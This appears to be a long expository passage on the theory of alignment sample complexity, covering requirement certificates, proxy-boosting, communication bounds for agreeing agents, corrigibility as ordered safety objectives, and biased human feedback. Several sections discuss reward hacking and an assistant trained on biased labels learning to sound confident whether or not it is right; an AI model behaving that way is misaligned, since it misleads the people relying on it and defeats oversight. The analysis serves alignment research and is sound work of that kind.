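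### Measuring the gap

After training h, developers may want to know how much worse it does on requirements in general than on those it trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by the square of the amount by which h's loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if the loss is within it. The misalignment gap is the average score over T minus the average over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the average training score is also small, because a system that violates every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

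The simplest estimate uses a sample of N requirements and k examples of each. The error from chance differences between requirements shrinks as 1/√N, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² requirements. The number of examples matters because small samples make the score too high on average. If a requirement has a threshold of 1/2 and a system fails exactly half of its examples, the true score is zero. With one example, though, the measured loss is 0 or 1, so the measured score is 0 or 1/4, which averages 1/8. With k examples the average is 1/(8k), and testing more requirements of this kind doesn't reduce it. Bringing this bias below ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples per requirement, or 1/ε³ in total. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula for this estimate gives about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples, with half of the examples coming from the training requirements.

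A multilevel estimator removes the extra factor of 1/ε. It tests most requirements on a single example, then uses smaller groups of requirements to measure how much the score changes when the sample doubles. For each requirement in these groups, it scores the whole sample and subtracts the average score of the sample's two halves. In the example with a threshold of 1/2, the average corrections are −1/16, −1/32 and so on, which gradually cancel the original 1/8.

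Most of the random error in the two halves cancels as well, so the corrections vary less and less as the samples grow, and fewer requirements are enough to estimate them. For every million requirements with one example, the method uses 354,000 with two, 125,000 with four and only about 700 with 128. That comes to 3.2 million examples, compared with 128 million if each of the million requirements had 128. The totals for requirements and examples are now both on the order of

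ln(1/δ) / ε².

The constants matter at ordinary levels of precision. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the multilevel method with the proof's allocation uses about 440 million examples, six times as many as the simple method, partly because it repeats the calculation 31 times for each average and takes the median. It also uses about 105 million new requirements, compared with 350,000 for the simple method. On these figures, the multilevel method needs fewer examples only when ε is below about 0.0015.

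Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that no method can improve on the order ln(1/δ)/ε² for either quantity in the worst case. Suppose the system always meets some requirements and always fails the others, and the share it fails is either 50% or 53%. Finding out which is like testing whether a coin is slightly biased, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² draws even if each draw reveals the exact score. But the constant in this lower bound is small. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound shows only that at least 156 requirements are needed, while the simple method needs 350,000 for its guarantee.

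Squaring also makes isolated failures hard to see. If a system exceeded 1% of its thresholds by 0.1 and met all the others, its average score would be 0.0001, far too small for an estimate with an error of 0.01 to detect.

### A certificate from 600 requirements

Developers may only want assurance that the system seriously violates few requirements, rather than a measurement of the gap. A violation is serious if the average loss exceeds τ + γ, where γ is a margin. To test the system, developers draw n new requirements and k examples of each, and accept it only if its measured loss on each of the n requirements is within the threshold τ.

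A system can seriously violate a requirement and still pass its test by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this with k examples is at most e^(−2kγ²). For γ = 0.1 and 35 examples, the bound is e^(−0.7), or just under one half.

Now suppose the system seriously violates more than a share ε of all requirements. Each random draw then has a chance of more than ε of being one of these, and the test exposes it at least half the time. So

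Pr[all n requirements pass] ≤ (1 − ε/2)^n ≤ e^(−nε/2),

which is at most δ when

n ≥ 2 × ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the task space or the system, which was also true of the earlier test of a finished reward model.

Thirty-five examples per requirement are enough because the test doesn't have to judge each requirement correctly. Developers can also test more requirements with fewer examples each, or the reverse. By the same calculation, 15,129 requirements with one example each or 347 requirements with 100 examples each would support the same conclusion. If requirements are harder to write than examples, it makes more sense to test fewer requirements with more examples each.

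The certificate protects against accepting a bad system, but a good system may still fail the test. Suppose every requirement allows a failure rate of 5%, and the system fails only 1% of the time. With 35 examples per requirement, two failures are enough to exceed the limit. This happens on about 5% of requirements, so the system has practically no chance of passing all 600. With 200 examples on each of 306 requirements, or 61,200 in all, it would pass more than 99% of the time, and the certificate would be just as strong.

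Even then, with a margin of 0.1, the certificate covers only failure rates above 15%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples per requirement from 35 to 3,466, and the total to about 2.1 million.

The developers must also finish the system before they draw the test requirements. If they keep revising and retesting a system that fails, a bad version will eventually pass by luck. Even if they draw new requirements each time, the chance that at least one of twenty bad versions passes could be as high as 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take 1,199 new requirements per attempt instead of 600.

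### Failures too rare to show up

A system can earn the certificate while seriously violating almost 1% of requirements. Suppose a failure affects a share p of them, and the test always recognises it. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when

n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p, for small p.

It takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of revealing a failure that affects 1% of requirements. That rises to about 30,000 tests if the failure affects one requirement in 10,000, and about three million if it affects one in a million.

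Doctors use the same rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n patients may still have a risk as high as 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, also applies the rule to subgroups of patients, and the same can be done with groups of requirements. If 60 of the 600 tested requirements concern medicine and the system passes all 60, it could still be violating 5% of medical requirements, even if every test was perfect.

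The tests must also be independent. If 600 requirements consist of twenty sets of thirty near-copies, they provide little more information than twenty requirements, and passing every test would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

Designers can make a dangerous failure easier to find by giving the relevant requirements more weight in T. If one requirement in ten concerns collisions, 60 tests will almost certainly expose a system that fails all of those. But a requirement nobody thought of has zero weight, so no number of tests drawn from T will reveal a violation of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, though it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. T must also include the conditions of actual use because, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out,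 a finite behavioural test provides evidence only about behaviour under test conditions.

### Meeting the requirements used in training

So far the system has been finished before anyone tests it. Training it to meet many thresholds at once is a separate problem, because ordinary training minimises an average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's method, proxy-boosting, gets around this by changing the weights in the average:

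1. Train a model on a weighted average of the losses, starting with equal weights.
2. Test the model on new examples of every training requirement.
3. Increase the relative weight of the requirements on which it did worst, and train another model.

After many rounds, the method keeps all the models and picks one at random each time the system has to act. If the models keep violating a requirement, its weight grows until training has to concentrate on it.

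The guarantee assumes that some single model meets every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training finds a nearly optimal model for any weighting that comes up. If ρ is the margin left after allowing for imperfect training, 32 × ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ² rounds are enough. With 600 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means training about 30,000 models. This is too many to be practical for a large language model, though far fewer rounds might work.

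The combined system then meets every training requirement with probability at least 1 − δ, but its individual models may not. For example, if one model violates a traffic rule 20% of the time and another never does, picking between them with equal probability gives a violation rate of 10%, which meets a 10% limit.

The proof covers only the training requirements because the procedure uses no information about any others. Two systems could meet the same 600 requirements and differ completely on the next one. Developers who want evidence about new requirements still have to sample some and run the certificate on them.

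### How many requirements does learning need?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must be trained on before it will also meet new ones. Baxter's model has the same two levels of sampling, but it lets the learner fit a separate rule to each task, whereas here a single system must satisfy all the requirements.

If there are finitely many candidate systems, and the learner knows the exact average loss of each on every training requirement, the finite-class argument works with requirements in place of answers. For the 3^40 conjunctions with ε = δ = 0.05, about 9,500 training requirements are enough to put every candidate's violation rate on them within five percentage points of its rate on T, with at least 95% probability. If the learner finds a candidate that meets all the training requirements, 939 are enough to keep its violation rate on T to at most 5%,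 with the same probability. For a large neural network, the formula is as useless for planning as it was for counting comparisons.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested how far success carries over to new constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It compared 25 types of constraint from a popular benchmark with 58 new ones. The table shows how an eight-billion-parameter Tülu model scored before and after reinforcement learning on the 25 benchmark types and 29 others. None of the 58 new types appeared in training.

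| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 25 familiar constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| 58 new constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| General chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Training on some constraints clearly helped with others, but a large gap remained. Part of that gap exists because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for the new test, so it doesn't all reflect a failure to generalise. The last row shows the risk to requirements left out of training altogether. The model learned to put the checkable constraint ahead of its assigned task, and its general replies got worse.

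Variety in the training constraints helped, as Baxter's theory would suggest. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the model on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. Leaving out all length constraints considerably hurt performance on the familiar benchmark, while leaving out those about upper and lower case made little difference. The number of requirements alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will learn from them.

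Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, reach a related conclusion with an economic model. They assume that training an agent in some situations changes its preferences, which affects what it does in others. If only certain patterns of bias are possible, a trainer can improve the agent's behavior in untrained situations by over-correcting, for example by teaching an overconfident agent to be more cautious than the trainer wants. But if any pattern of bias is possible, over-correcting no longer helps in those situations, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

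### Testing an agent that has a simple reward

With stronger assumptions, a few questions can replace thousands of tests. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare these questions to a driving test that a person could give to any robot in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a robot aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the human's reward function. They assume that the robot acts rationally on its own reward function, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same k known features.

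The robot's weights don't have to match the human's. They only have to make the same actions best. If w′ is the robot's list of weights, then for every state, every best action a and every inferior action b, it is enough that

w′ · (features that follow from a − features that follow from b) > 0.

Most of these inequalities follow from a few of the others, so the tester can discard them. In one example, a robot crosses an island where the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, -1 for each step on land and -50 for each step in water. The tester can determine whether any rational robot is aligned by asking two questions: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water. A tester who can instead ask for the reward of individual states needs at most k answers to work out all the weights.

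Brown and colleagues also tried the approach in a driving simulator, where the tester can't write down the human's reward. A program elicited preferences between pairs of trajectories and turned them into a test. With simulated human answers, one six-question test, selected from 100 elicited preferences, correctly classified every reward function in the evaluation. With answers from real people, a pilot version was right 72% of the time.

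Two queries can provably verify approximate alignment in infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But each query requires the robot to give its entire policy in an environment built for the test, so a single answer may contain thousands of decisions.

Six questions can reveal so much because the robot is assumed to be rational, which connects each answer to everything else it will do. If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, since the robot might choose differently the next time it reaches the same state. The certificate needs 21,000 examples because it makes no assumption about why the system behaves as it does. A language model's answers might rank privacy above speed, yet the model might still reveal a neighbour's diagnosis when someone asks. The six questions would miss this failure, but the certificate could detect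 it if enough of the requirements in T concerned privacy.

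## Would a perfectly rational AI still need this much communication?

A system that reasoned perfectly might need less feedback than an ordinary learner, because it could draw every conclusion that a person's answers allow. Nayebi studies this ideal case, using cooperative agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, have unlimited computing power, and receive every message correctly. He asks how much they still have to communicate.

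### Talking until expectations match

There are N agents, including people and AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective j has up to D possible states, one of which is true, and a function f_j that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for every state, and with private information that rules some states out. The agents announce the value they expect f_j to have. A listener can then rule out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else.

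Suppose a person and an assistant are judging whether a reply respects privacy. The reply has a value of 0 if it mentions a neighbour's diagnosis without the neighbour's consent, and 1 otherwise. The person knows whether the neighbour consented, and the assistant knows whether the reply mentions the diagnosis. Both consider the four possible states equally likely. If the neighbour consented and the reply mentions the diagnosis, the person expects a value of 1 and the assistant expects 1/2. When the person announces 1, the assistant can infer that the neighbour consented, so it also expects 1.

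The conversation can stop when, for every objective j and every two agents i and k,

Pr(|Eᵢ[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ is agent i's expectation given everything it has learned. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different expectations. Nayebi also allows the priors to differ. He measures the difference by a distance ν, which for two agents is the sum over all states of the gap between their probabilities. If one agent gives a dangerous state a probability of 10% and the other gives it 30%, and there is only one other state, then ν = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

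### A few hundred bits or a few trillion

Nayebi's general lower bound covers every possible way of communicating. For some objectives and priors, the agents need at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

He proves a larger bound for a restricted class of protocols, M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits. He also gives a procedure that he argues always reaches agreement within the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²) messages.

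The table shows the size of each for ten objectives and two agents, with ε = δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.1. It ignores constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| | D = 2^20 | D = 2^40 |
|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | 173 bits | 173 bits |
| Restricted lower bound | 4.2 million bits | 4.4 trillion bits |
| Upper bound, first term | 42 million messages | 44 trillion messages |
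| Upper bound, second term | 20 billion messages | 20 billion messages |

Only one of the bounds applies to every protocol, and it is also the only one that doesn't depend on D. It comes to 173 bits, or about 22 characters of plain text. By contrast, sending 44 trillion messages at one per second would take 1.4 million years.

The first term of the upper bound comes from counting how often agents can learn something. Each agent sorts the D states into groups, where it can't tell apart the states within a group. Learning something splits a group, which can happen at most D − 1 times before each group contains one state. N agents can therefore make fewer than N × D splits in total. If the agents pass messages around a ring, it may take about N messages for information to reach an agent that learns from it, so each objective needs at most on the order of N² × D messages.

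By then, according to the proof, the agents' beliefs are consistent with a common prior, and the second term covers the rest of the conversation. The agents' expectations move up and down like a random walk, in steps of about ε, until they meet. The factor N⁷ comes from allowing for every pair of agents. The factor M³ comes from dividing the permitted failure probability among M objectives and then holding M conversations. In the table, the second term is larger than the first until D exceeds about 500 million.

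Nayebi also proves a bound for "smooth" protocols, in which the agents' beliefs must not end up further apart than they began. This bound replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε). Since he assumes that ν is at most 1, the requirement at most doubles when ε is 1/2 or less, so it stays the same up to a constant factor.

### Where the factor D comes from

The restricted bound depends on two conditions. First, each bit may shift the relative likelihood of any two states by only a limited factor, which Nayebi considers realistic because people and AI systems usually change their minds gradually. Second, the agents must reach agreement by first satisfying a set of equations, due to Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, that make their beliefs compatible with a common prior.

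A small example suggests that the second condition is responsible for D. The states are in a row. The person can't tell state 1 from state 2, state 3 from state 4, and so on. The assistant can't tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. This arrangement meets the theorem's requirements on what the agents know. If the true state is 4, the person knows it is 3 or 4, and the assistant knows it is 4 or 5. The person's pairs are numbered from the left, so state 4 is in pair 2 and state 5 is in pair 3. If the person says "my pair has an even number", the assistant knows the state is 4. After one similar bit from the assistant, the person knows this too.

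Both agents now know the state, so they agree exactly, whatever their priors were. They used two bits, and would still need only two if the row had a trillion states. Ten such objectives take 20 bits, compared with 4.4 trillion in the table.

Such a plain statement breaks the first condition because it would have probability 0 in some states and 1 in others. The agents can meet the condition by giving noisy answers and repeating them. If each answer is wrong 27% of the time, like a Bradley–Terry comparison with a reward gap of 1, it shifts the relative likelihood of two states by a factor of at most 2.7. Repeating each of the 20 bits a hundred times would take 2,000 bits, which still doesn't depend on D, and would almost certainly identify the true state unless the priors were extremely lopsided.

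The theorem doesn't rule this out, because agents who talk this way deal with the state they are in without first reconciling their beliefs about the whole row. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi informally described the result as a bound on "well-behaved" communication. The formal version is narrower, and its factor of D comes from one way of reaching agreement.

### Adding up pairs of agents

The general bound contains N² because its proof counts every pair of agents separately. In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) assigns log(1/ε) bits to each pair and adds them together. The published version states the same bound. But one message can inform many pairs, so the total needed may be less than this sum.

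Suppose each of 100 agents has a private number between 0 and 1, and f is the sum. Every pair starts out disagreeing, since each agent knows only its own number. With ε = 0.05, counting 4.3 bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives about 21,400 bits. The agents can use fewer bits by making one agent a hub. The other 99 send it their numbers, and it sends each of them the sum. Messages of 12 bits are precise enough, so this takes 198 × 12 = 2,376 bits. If everyone can hear every message, as Nayebi's framework allows, each agent announces its number once, which takes 1,200 bits. Either way, the number of bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, N, apart from a logarithmic factor.

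This example also has f ranging from 0 to 100, while the framework requires a range of 0 to 1. Nayebi points out that any function can be rescaled to fit. But dividing this one by 100 also divides the disagreements by 100. No two agents then differ by more than 0.01 at the start, so they already agree to within 0.05 before exchanging any messages. A proof that uses functions outside the permitted range therefore has to adjust ε as well.

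None of this refutes the lower bound, which requires only that some hard problem exists. Problems in which the agents have different priors can be arbitrarily hard. Suppose one agent believes that f is 1 with probability 10%, another believes 90%, and neither has more information. They can announce these figures forever without learning anything about the state, because nothing they hear depends on it. This counts against the upper bound, whose proof assumes that continuing disagreement must eventually produce a message that rules something out. In this example, no message does. The theorem seems to need another condition, such as that the agents can pool enough information to identify the state.

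### The dependence on M survives

Adding up the bits needed for each objective also needs an argument, since answering several questions together can take fewer bits than answering them separately. A simple case shows that M does belong in the bound.

A person has M unrelated numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and f_j is simply the jth number. The person knows every value exactly. The assistant knows none, so it must end up with M estimates that are each within ε of the truth. A conversation of B bits can go in at most 2^B ways, and each leads to one list of estimates. That list is accurate enough for at most a fraction (2ε)^M of the possible numbers. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the agents therefore need

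B ≥ M × log₂(1/(2ε)) − log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

For ten objectives and ε = δ = 0.05, the human and the AI must exchange at least 34 bits. Allowing failure in 5% of cases lowers this minimum by less than a tenth of a bit. For 10,000 objectives, the minimum is about 33,000 bits. The bound holds even if the two share a prior and can compute anything instantly.

A perfectly rational AI therefore still needs the missing information. If people provide it through comparisons with a reward gap of 1, each answer conveys at most about 0.16 bits, because answers are often wrong. Conveying the 34 bits then takes roughly 200 comparisons, which is still modest for ten objectives. The requirement grows exponentially only if M does, and it depends on the objectives being unrelated. If ten shared numbers determined all 10,000 values, as with the shared features described earlier, the person could communicate just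 those ten numbers.

### Agents that have to estimate

Real agents can't work out exactly what others expect, so Nayebi lets them estimate it by drawing random states from one another's beliefs and evaluating f in each. To interpret a message, an agent must simulate what the speaker would have sent in other states, which depends on how the speaker interpreted the previous message, and so on back to the first. If each step needs B samples, a conversation of T messages needs on the order of B^T. With B = 100, ten messages take 10^20 samples.

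The resulting numbers of steps are enormous because the earlier bounds on the number of messages now appear as exponents. Nayebi gives an example in which two agents share a prior and a single objective, and are allowed to differ by half the scale and to fail half the time. If they must also be hard for an observer to distinguish from perfect reasoners, his formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. Without that requirement, his other theorem gives a number with about 37,000 digits, which is still far beyond any computer.

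Both figures are upper bounds. Agents who follow this procedure would eventually agree, but agreement doesn't necessarily take that long. Two agents who can simply describe what they know don't need to simulate each other so deeply.

Nayebi does prove one lower bound for these agents, which concerns rare states. If two agents' priors differ by ν, in some cases the procedure must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. For a difference of one in a million, that is about a million samples. He then considers a state so rare that ν is about e^(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in D. With D = 100 states, ν would be about 4 × 10^(−44).

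He concludes from this result that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means scoring well on a learned reward by exploiting its mistakes instead of doing what people want. Finite samples will miss some rare states, and the reward may be wrong there.

But the agents in this example have little to disagree about. Since f lies between 0 and 1, a difference of ν between the priors changes its expected value by at most ν/2. If ε is 0.05 and ν is 4 × 10^(−44), the agents start out in agreement unless their private information separates them, and they don't need to discover the rare state by sampling. The rare state matters only if people care about it far more than its probability suggests, or judge it as a separate objective.

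The learned reward can also be right in states the sample missed, just as the weighted sum of correctness and brevity gave the right answer in situations nobody had looked at. Hacking occurs only if the reward is wrong in some state and the system finds that state and gains by going there. The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim, that no finite sample can exclude reward hacking for every possible objective. That is enough to support Nayebi's practical advice, which is to concentrate oversight on the parts of the state space where mistakes are most dangerous, and test those adversarially, instead of trying to cover everything equally.

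### Agreeing is different from learning what people want

Agents can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose a reply is right if it uses the units the reader wants, either metric or imperial. The person knows which units the reader wants, and the assistant knows which units the reply uses. If all combinations are equally likely, each of them puts the probability that the reply is right at 1/2, whatever they know. They satisfy the criterion before they communicate, although the reply is wrong half the time, and telling each other "1/2" would never reveal whether it is right.

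*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) proves that agreement does guarantee accuracy under a further condition, called rectangle substitutes. Roughly, each agent's information must be less valuable to someone who already has the other's. In the example it is more valuable, because each piece of information is worthless alone but the two together determine the answer.

The framework also differs from reward learning in what the agents don't know. In the examples so far, both agents know the function f but are uncertain about the state. Nayebi's bounded agents can also evaluate f in any state they choose. A reward learner has the opposite problem, because it can read the request and both replies but doesn't know how a person would value them.

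Reward learning fits this framework if the state includes the person's preference rule. The number of states then grows with the number of possible rules. Identifying one of the 3^40 conjunctions from earlier takes 64 bits, so a perfectly rational AI needs little feedback to learn it. Identifying an arbitrary rule over the same forty features takes 1.1 trillion bits, which would require an impossible amount of feedback even for a perfectly rational AI.

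### Did pretraining already pay for the bits?

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it feedback. In an online discussion of Nayebi's paper, one reader suggested that this might make a large M manageable, because human values could be complex and fragile yet almost entirely deducible from the training text. People would then only have to indicate which of the things the model had learned were the values it should follow.

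Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the lower bound. A pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and a model that can use it must have already resolved the same ambiguity among M objectives during pretraining. The bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed but said some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Thirty trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store.

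Nayebi's bound sets a minimum on the total information the AI must receive, and pretraining can't reduce that total. But a developer deciding how many comparisons to commission cares only about the part that people still have to provide. In the example with 10,000 unrelated numbers, the assistant would need 33,000 bits if it knew nothing about the numbers in advance. If its training text had narrowed them down to a million possible lists, 20 bits would be enough to pick the right one.

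There is enough text, about 30 billion times those 33,000 bits. Whether it contains the right information is an empirical question. Text covers what people say about privacy more fully than what a particular hospital's patients would accept, and it contains many accounts of bad conduct as well as good. Feedback must also distinguish between candidates that fit the text equally well. If two candidates differ only in rare situations, the comparison that separates them may be hard to find, even though its answer is just one bit.

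### A short list of values

Because the communication needed grows with M, specifying all human values is impractical, so Nayebi proposes aligning AI systems on a small set that people can agree on. A particular product might need only a few values anyway; a coding assistant, for example, doesn't need a complete theory of morality. Nayebi also recommends delegating some objectives or revealing them gradually.

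For a more general set, he proposes corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI system or shut it down. His follow-up paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides it into five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the system's off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its ordinary task. Success at the task can never compensate for violating a higher objective, as it could if the five were combined in a weighted sum.

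Under strict priorities, a system that is never quite certain it has satisfied its first objective may keep working on it forever and ignore the rest. When a reader raised this problem, Nayebi answered that the four safety objectives test only the next action. Waiting for approval always satisfies the first, for instance, so the system doesn't have to predict the distant future before moving on to the next objective. The reader agreed that this would work in the formal model but doubted that a system short-sighted in exactly this way would be easy to build.

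Another reader asked whether the list needed a sixth objective, not killing everyone. Nayebi said it would fit under avoiding irreversible effects. That is a reasonable place for it, but it shows that M depends on how one groups objectives. Bundling a hundred unrelated requirements under one heading reduces M from 100 to 1 without reducing what people have to explain. Agents could also agree on the bundle's overall value while disagreeing about its parts.

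The proposal therefore saves feedback only if the chosen values are simple. Deferring to people may be simple, since a system can check whether it has received approval. But judging which effects are irreversible may require extensive knowledge of medicine, finance or ecosystems, and the system may still need feedback about whichever task it performs. The proposal would, however, give people more time to correct mistakes about the values it leaves out.

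### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a related claim about RLHF. They argue that no such system can have all three of the following properties:

- it represents diverse human values to within ε
- the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially
- it is robust, to within δ, against adversarial inputs and changes in the distribution.

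Their δ is a tolerance for failures of robustness, not the probability that a guarantee fails. They claim that, for a global population with ε at most 0.01 and δ at most 0.001, a system needs at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

The strict tolerances and the required robustness against an adversary both make the problem harder than predicting typical preferences. Also, the communication needed grows exponentially only if the system can't exploit regularities across contexts, such as a few weights that settle every case.

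The result also concerns operations a computer can carry out, not human answers. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that current systems collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from fairly uniform groups of labellers, and that representing the whole world would take 10 million to 100 million. But 2^d already exceeds 100 million when d is 27. By their own figures, then, representation needs far fewer samples than the exponential number of operations they say is needed to achieve representation and robustness together.

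## When does more feedback not help?

The bounds on comparisons shrink as people give more answers, but the bounds rely on the assumption that these answers favour the better reply on average. That assumption fails for the labeller mentioned earlier, who rewards confidence even when the reply is wrong.

### Errors that don't average out

Suppose an assistant has two replies to a factual question, one correct but cautious and the other wrong but confident. The true reward gives correctness a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0, so labellers should pick the correct reply 73% of the time. But the labellers don't check the facts, and they answer as if confidence had a weight of 1.4. The reward gap between the correct and wrong replies is then 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and they pick the correct reply only 40% of the time.

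With n labellers, the share who pick the correct reply typically differs from 40% by about √(0.4 × 0.6/n). This random error shrinks as n grows. The difference between 40% and 73% is systematic error, which doesn't depend on n.

| Answers | Typical random error | Systematic error | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 33 points | 40% |
| 25 | 9.8 points | 33 points | 15% |
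| 101 | 4.9 points | 33 points | 2% |
| 10,001 | 0.5 points | 33 points | practically 0% |

With 101 answers, systematic error already accounts for 98% of the mean squared error, so the next 9,900 answers barely reduce it. A test on new comparisons wouldn't reveal the systematic error if the same labellers answered them. The learner could still meet its PAC guarantee, because the guarantee covers error measured against the labels.

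The labellers may also be right most of the time. When the correct reply is the confident one, the gap is 2.4 and the labellers pick it 92% of the time. If 95% of pairs are like this, a reward model that copies the labellers will score the right reply higher in 95% of pairs. But an assistant trained to score highly on that reward model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

### Bias in a small share of situations

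In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how much feedback it takes to overcome a bias that affects only a share α of situations. He imagines two possible worlds whose reward functions differ only in those situations. Labels in those situations favour the better reply with probability 1/2 + b in the first world and 1/2 − b in the second. In all other situations, the labels are fair coin tosses.

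The learner doesn't know which world it is in. If γ is the reward it loses by acting on the wrong one, Gaikwad's theorem states that after n situations every learner loses, in at least one of the worlds, at least

(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4b × atanh(2b).

He then gives the learner an oracle that identifies the biased situations. With its help, he claims, the learner can bring the loss down to η after

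(1/(2αb²)) × ln(γ/η)

situations. This looks like a rescue from an exponential problem, but the exponential in the first formula makes the bound fall quickly as n grows. Take α = 0.05, b = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. For a loss of 0.001, the first formula requires at least 623 situations, while the oracle's method uses 3,912. Reducing the permitted loss a thousandfold raises the minimum only to about 2,330. Even if both theorems were correct, they wouldn't show that a learner without the oracle needs exponentially many answers, or that it needs more than a learner with one.

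The proof has a more serious problem. Suppose there are two replies, A and B, and A is better in the first world while B is better in the second. With b = 0.1, labels in the first world favour A 60% of the time. In the second world they favour the better reply, B, only 40% of the time, so they again favour A 60% of the time. Because the labels follow the same distribution in both worlds, no number of them can tell the learner which world it is in, and neither can an oracle that only shows where the bias occurs. If a mistake causes the same loss in both worlds, any learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them.

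Both of Gaikwad's proofs mistakenly treat "the label favours the truly better reply" as something the learner can observe. The learner can observe only which reply the label favours. The formulas would make sense if labels favoured the better reply 60% of the time in both worlds, but that would be ordinary noise, which more labels remove.

An oracle would help if it also revealed the direction of the bias. Gaikwad proposes something close to this, measuring the bias with adjudicated comparisons, in which someone has established the right answer separately. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 of these are enough to tell with 95% confidence whether labellers pick the right reply 60% or 40% of the time. If the biased situations make up 5% of the total and auditors can't recognise them in advance, the auditors must check about 3,000 comparisons to find 150 from those situations. Gaikwad also suggests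 training two preference models on different data and flagging the cases where they disagree. That could find many kinds of error, but not a bias that all the labellers share.

### Do people want it, or are they mistaken?

When 60% of labellers choose the confident reply, they may value confidence itself, or they may want the truth and take confidence as a sign of it. Both motives would produce the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity remains even if the learner knows exactly how a person would act in every situation.

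They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner always picks the action that earns the most reward. Real planners include habits, biases and limits on memory. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it. Here are four explanations of why the nurse in the earlier example takes the corridor.

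| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To let patients sleep | She picks the best route for her goal |
| To wake patients | She picks the worst route for her goal |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the corridor out of habit |
| To take the corridor | She picks the best route for her goal |

Demonstrations in other buildings could narrow down her reward only because the learner assumed she was rational. Without that assumption, each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does in every building. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem implying that, whatever policy an AI follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

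Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, would not reveal what the nurse wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any valid pair can generate the nurse's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than that behaviour. The explanation "she does this whatever she wants" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her goals and biases must contain more information. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite reward, because adding two minus signs to a program for the first row of the table gives a program for the second.

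The argument depends on which programming language is used. In a language designed for the purpose, the realistic explanation could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language, though "reasonable" has no settled definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that can't be learned from observation alone. These can be modest. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more than half of the time, which is enough to exclude the nurse who always defeats her own purpose. This assumption fails if people make the same mistake repeatedly, as the labellers do with confident replies. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention later work on learning the planner itself, which assumes either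 that people are close to this kind of noisy rationality or that the learner has examples that show how they plan.

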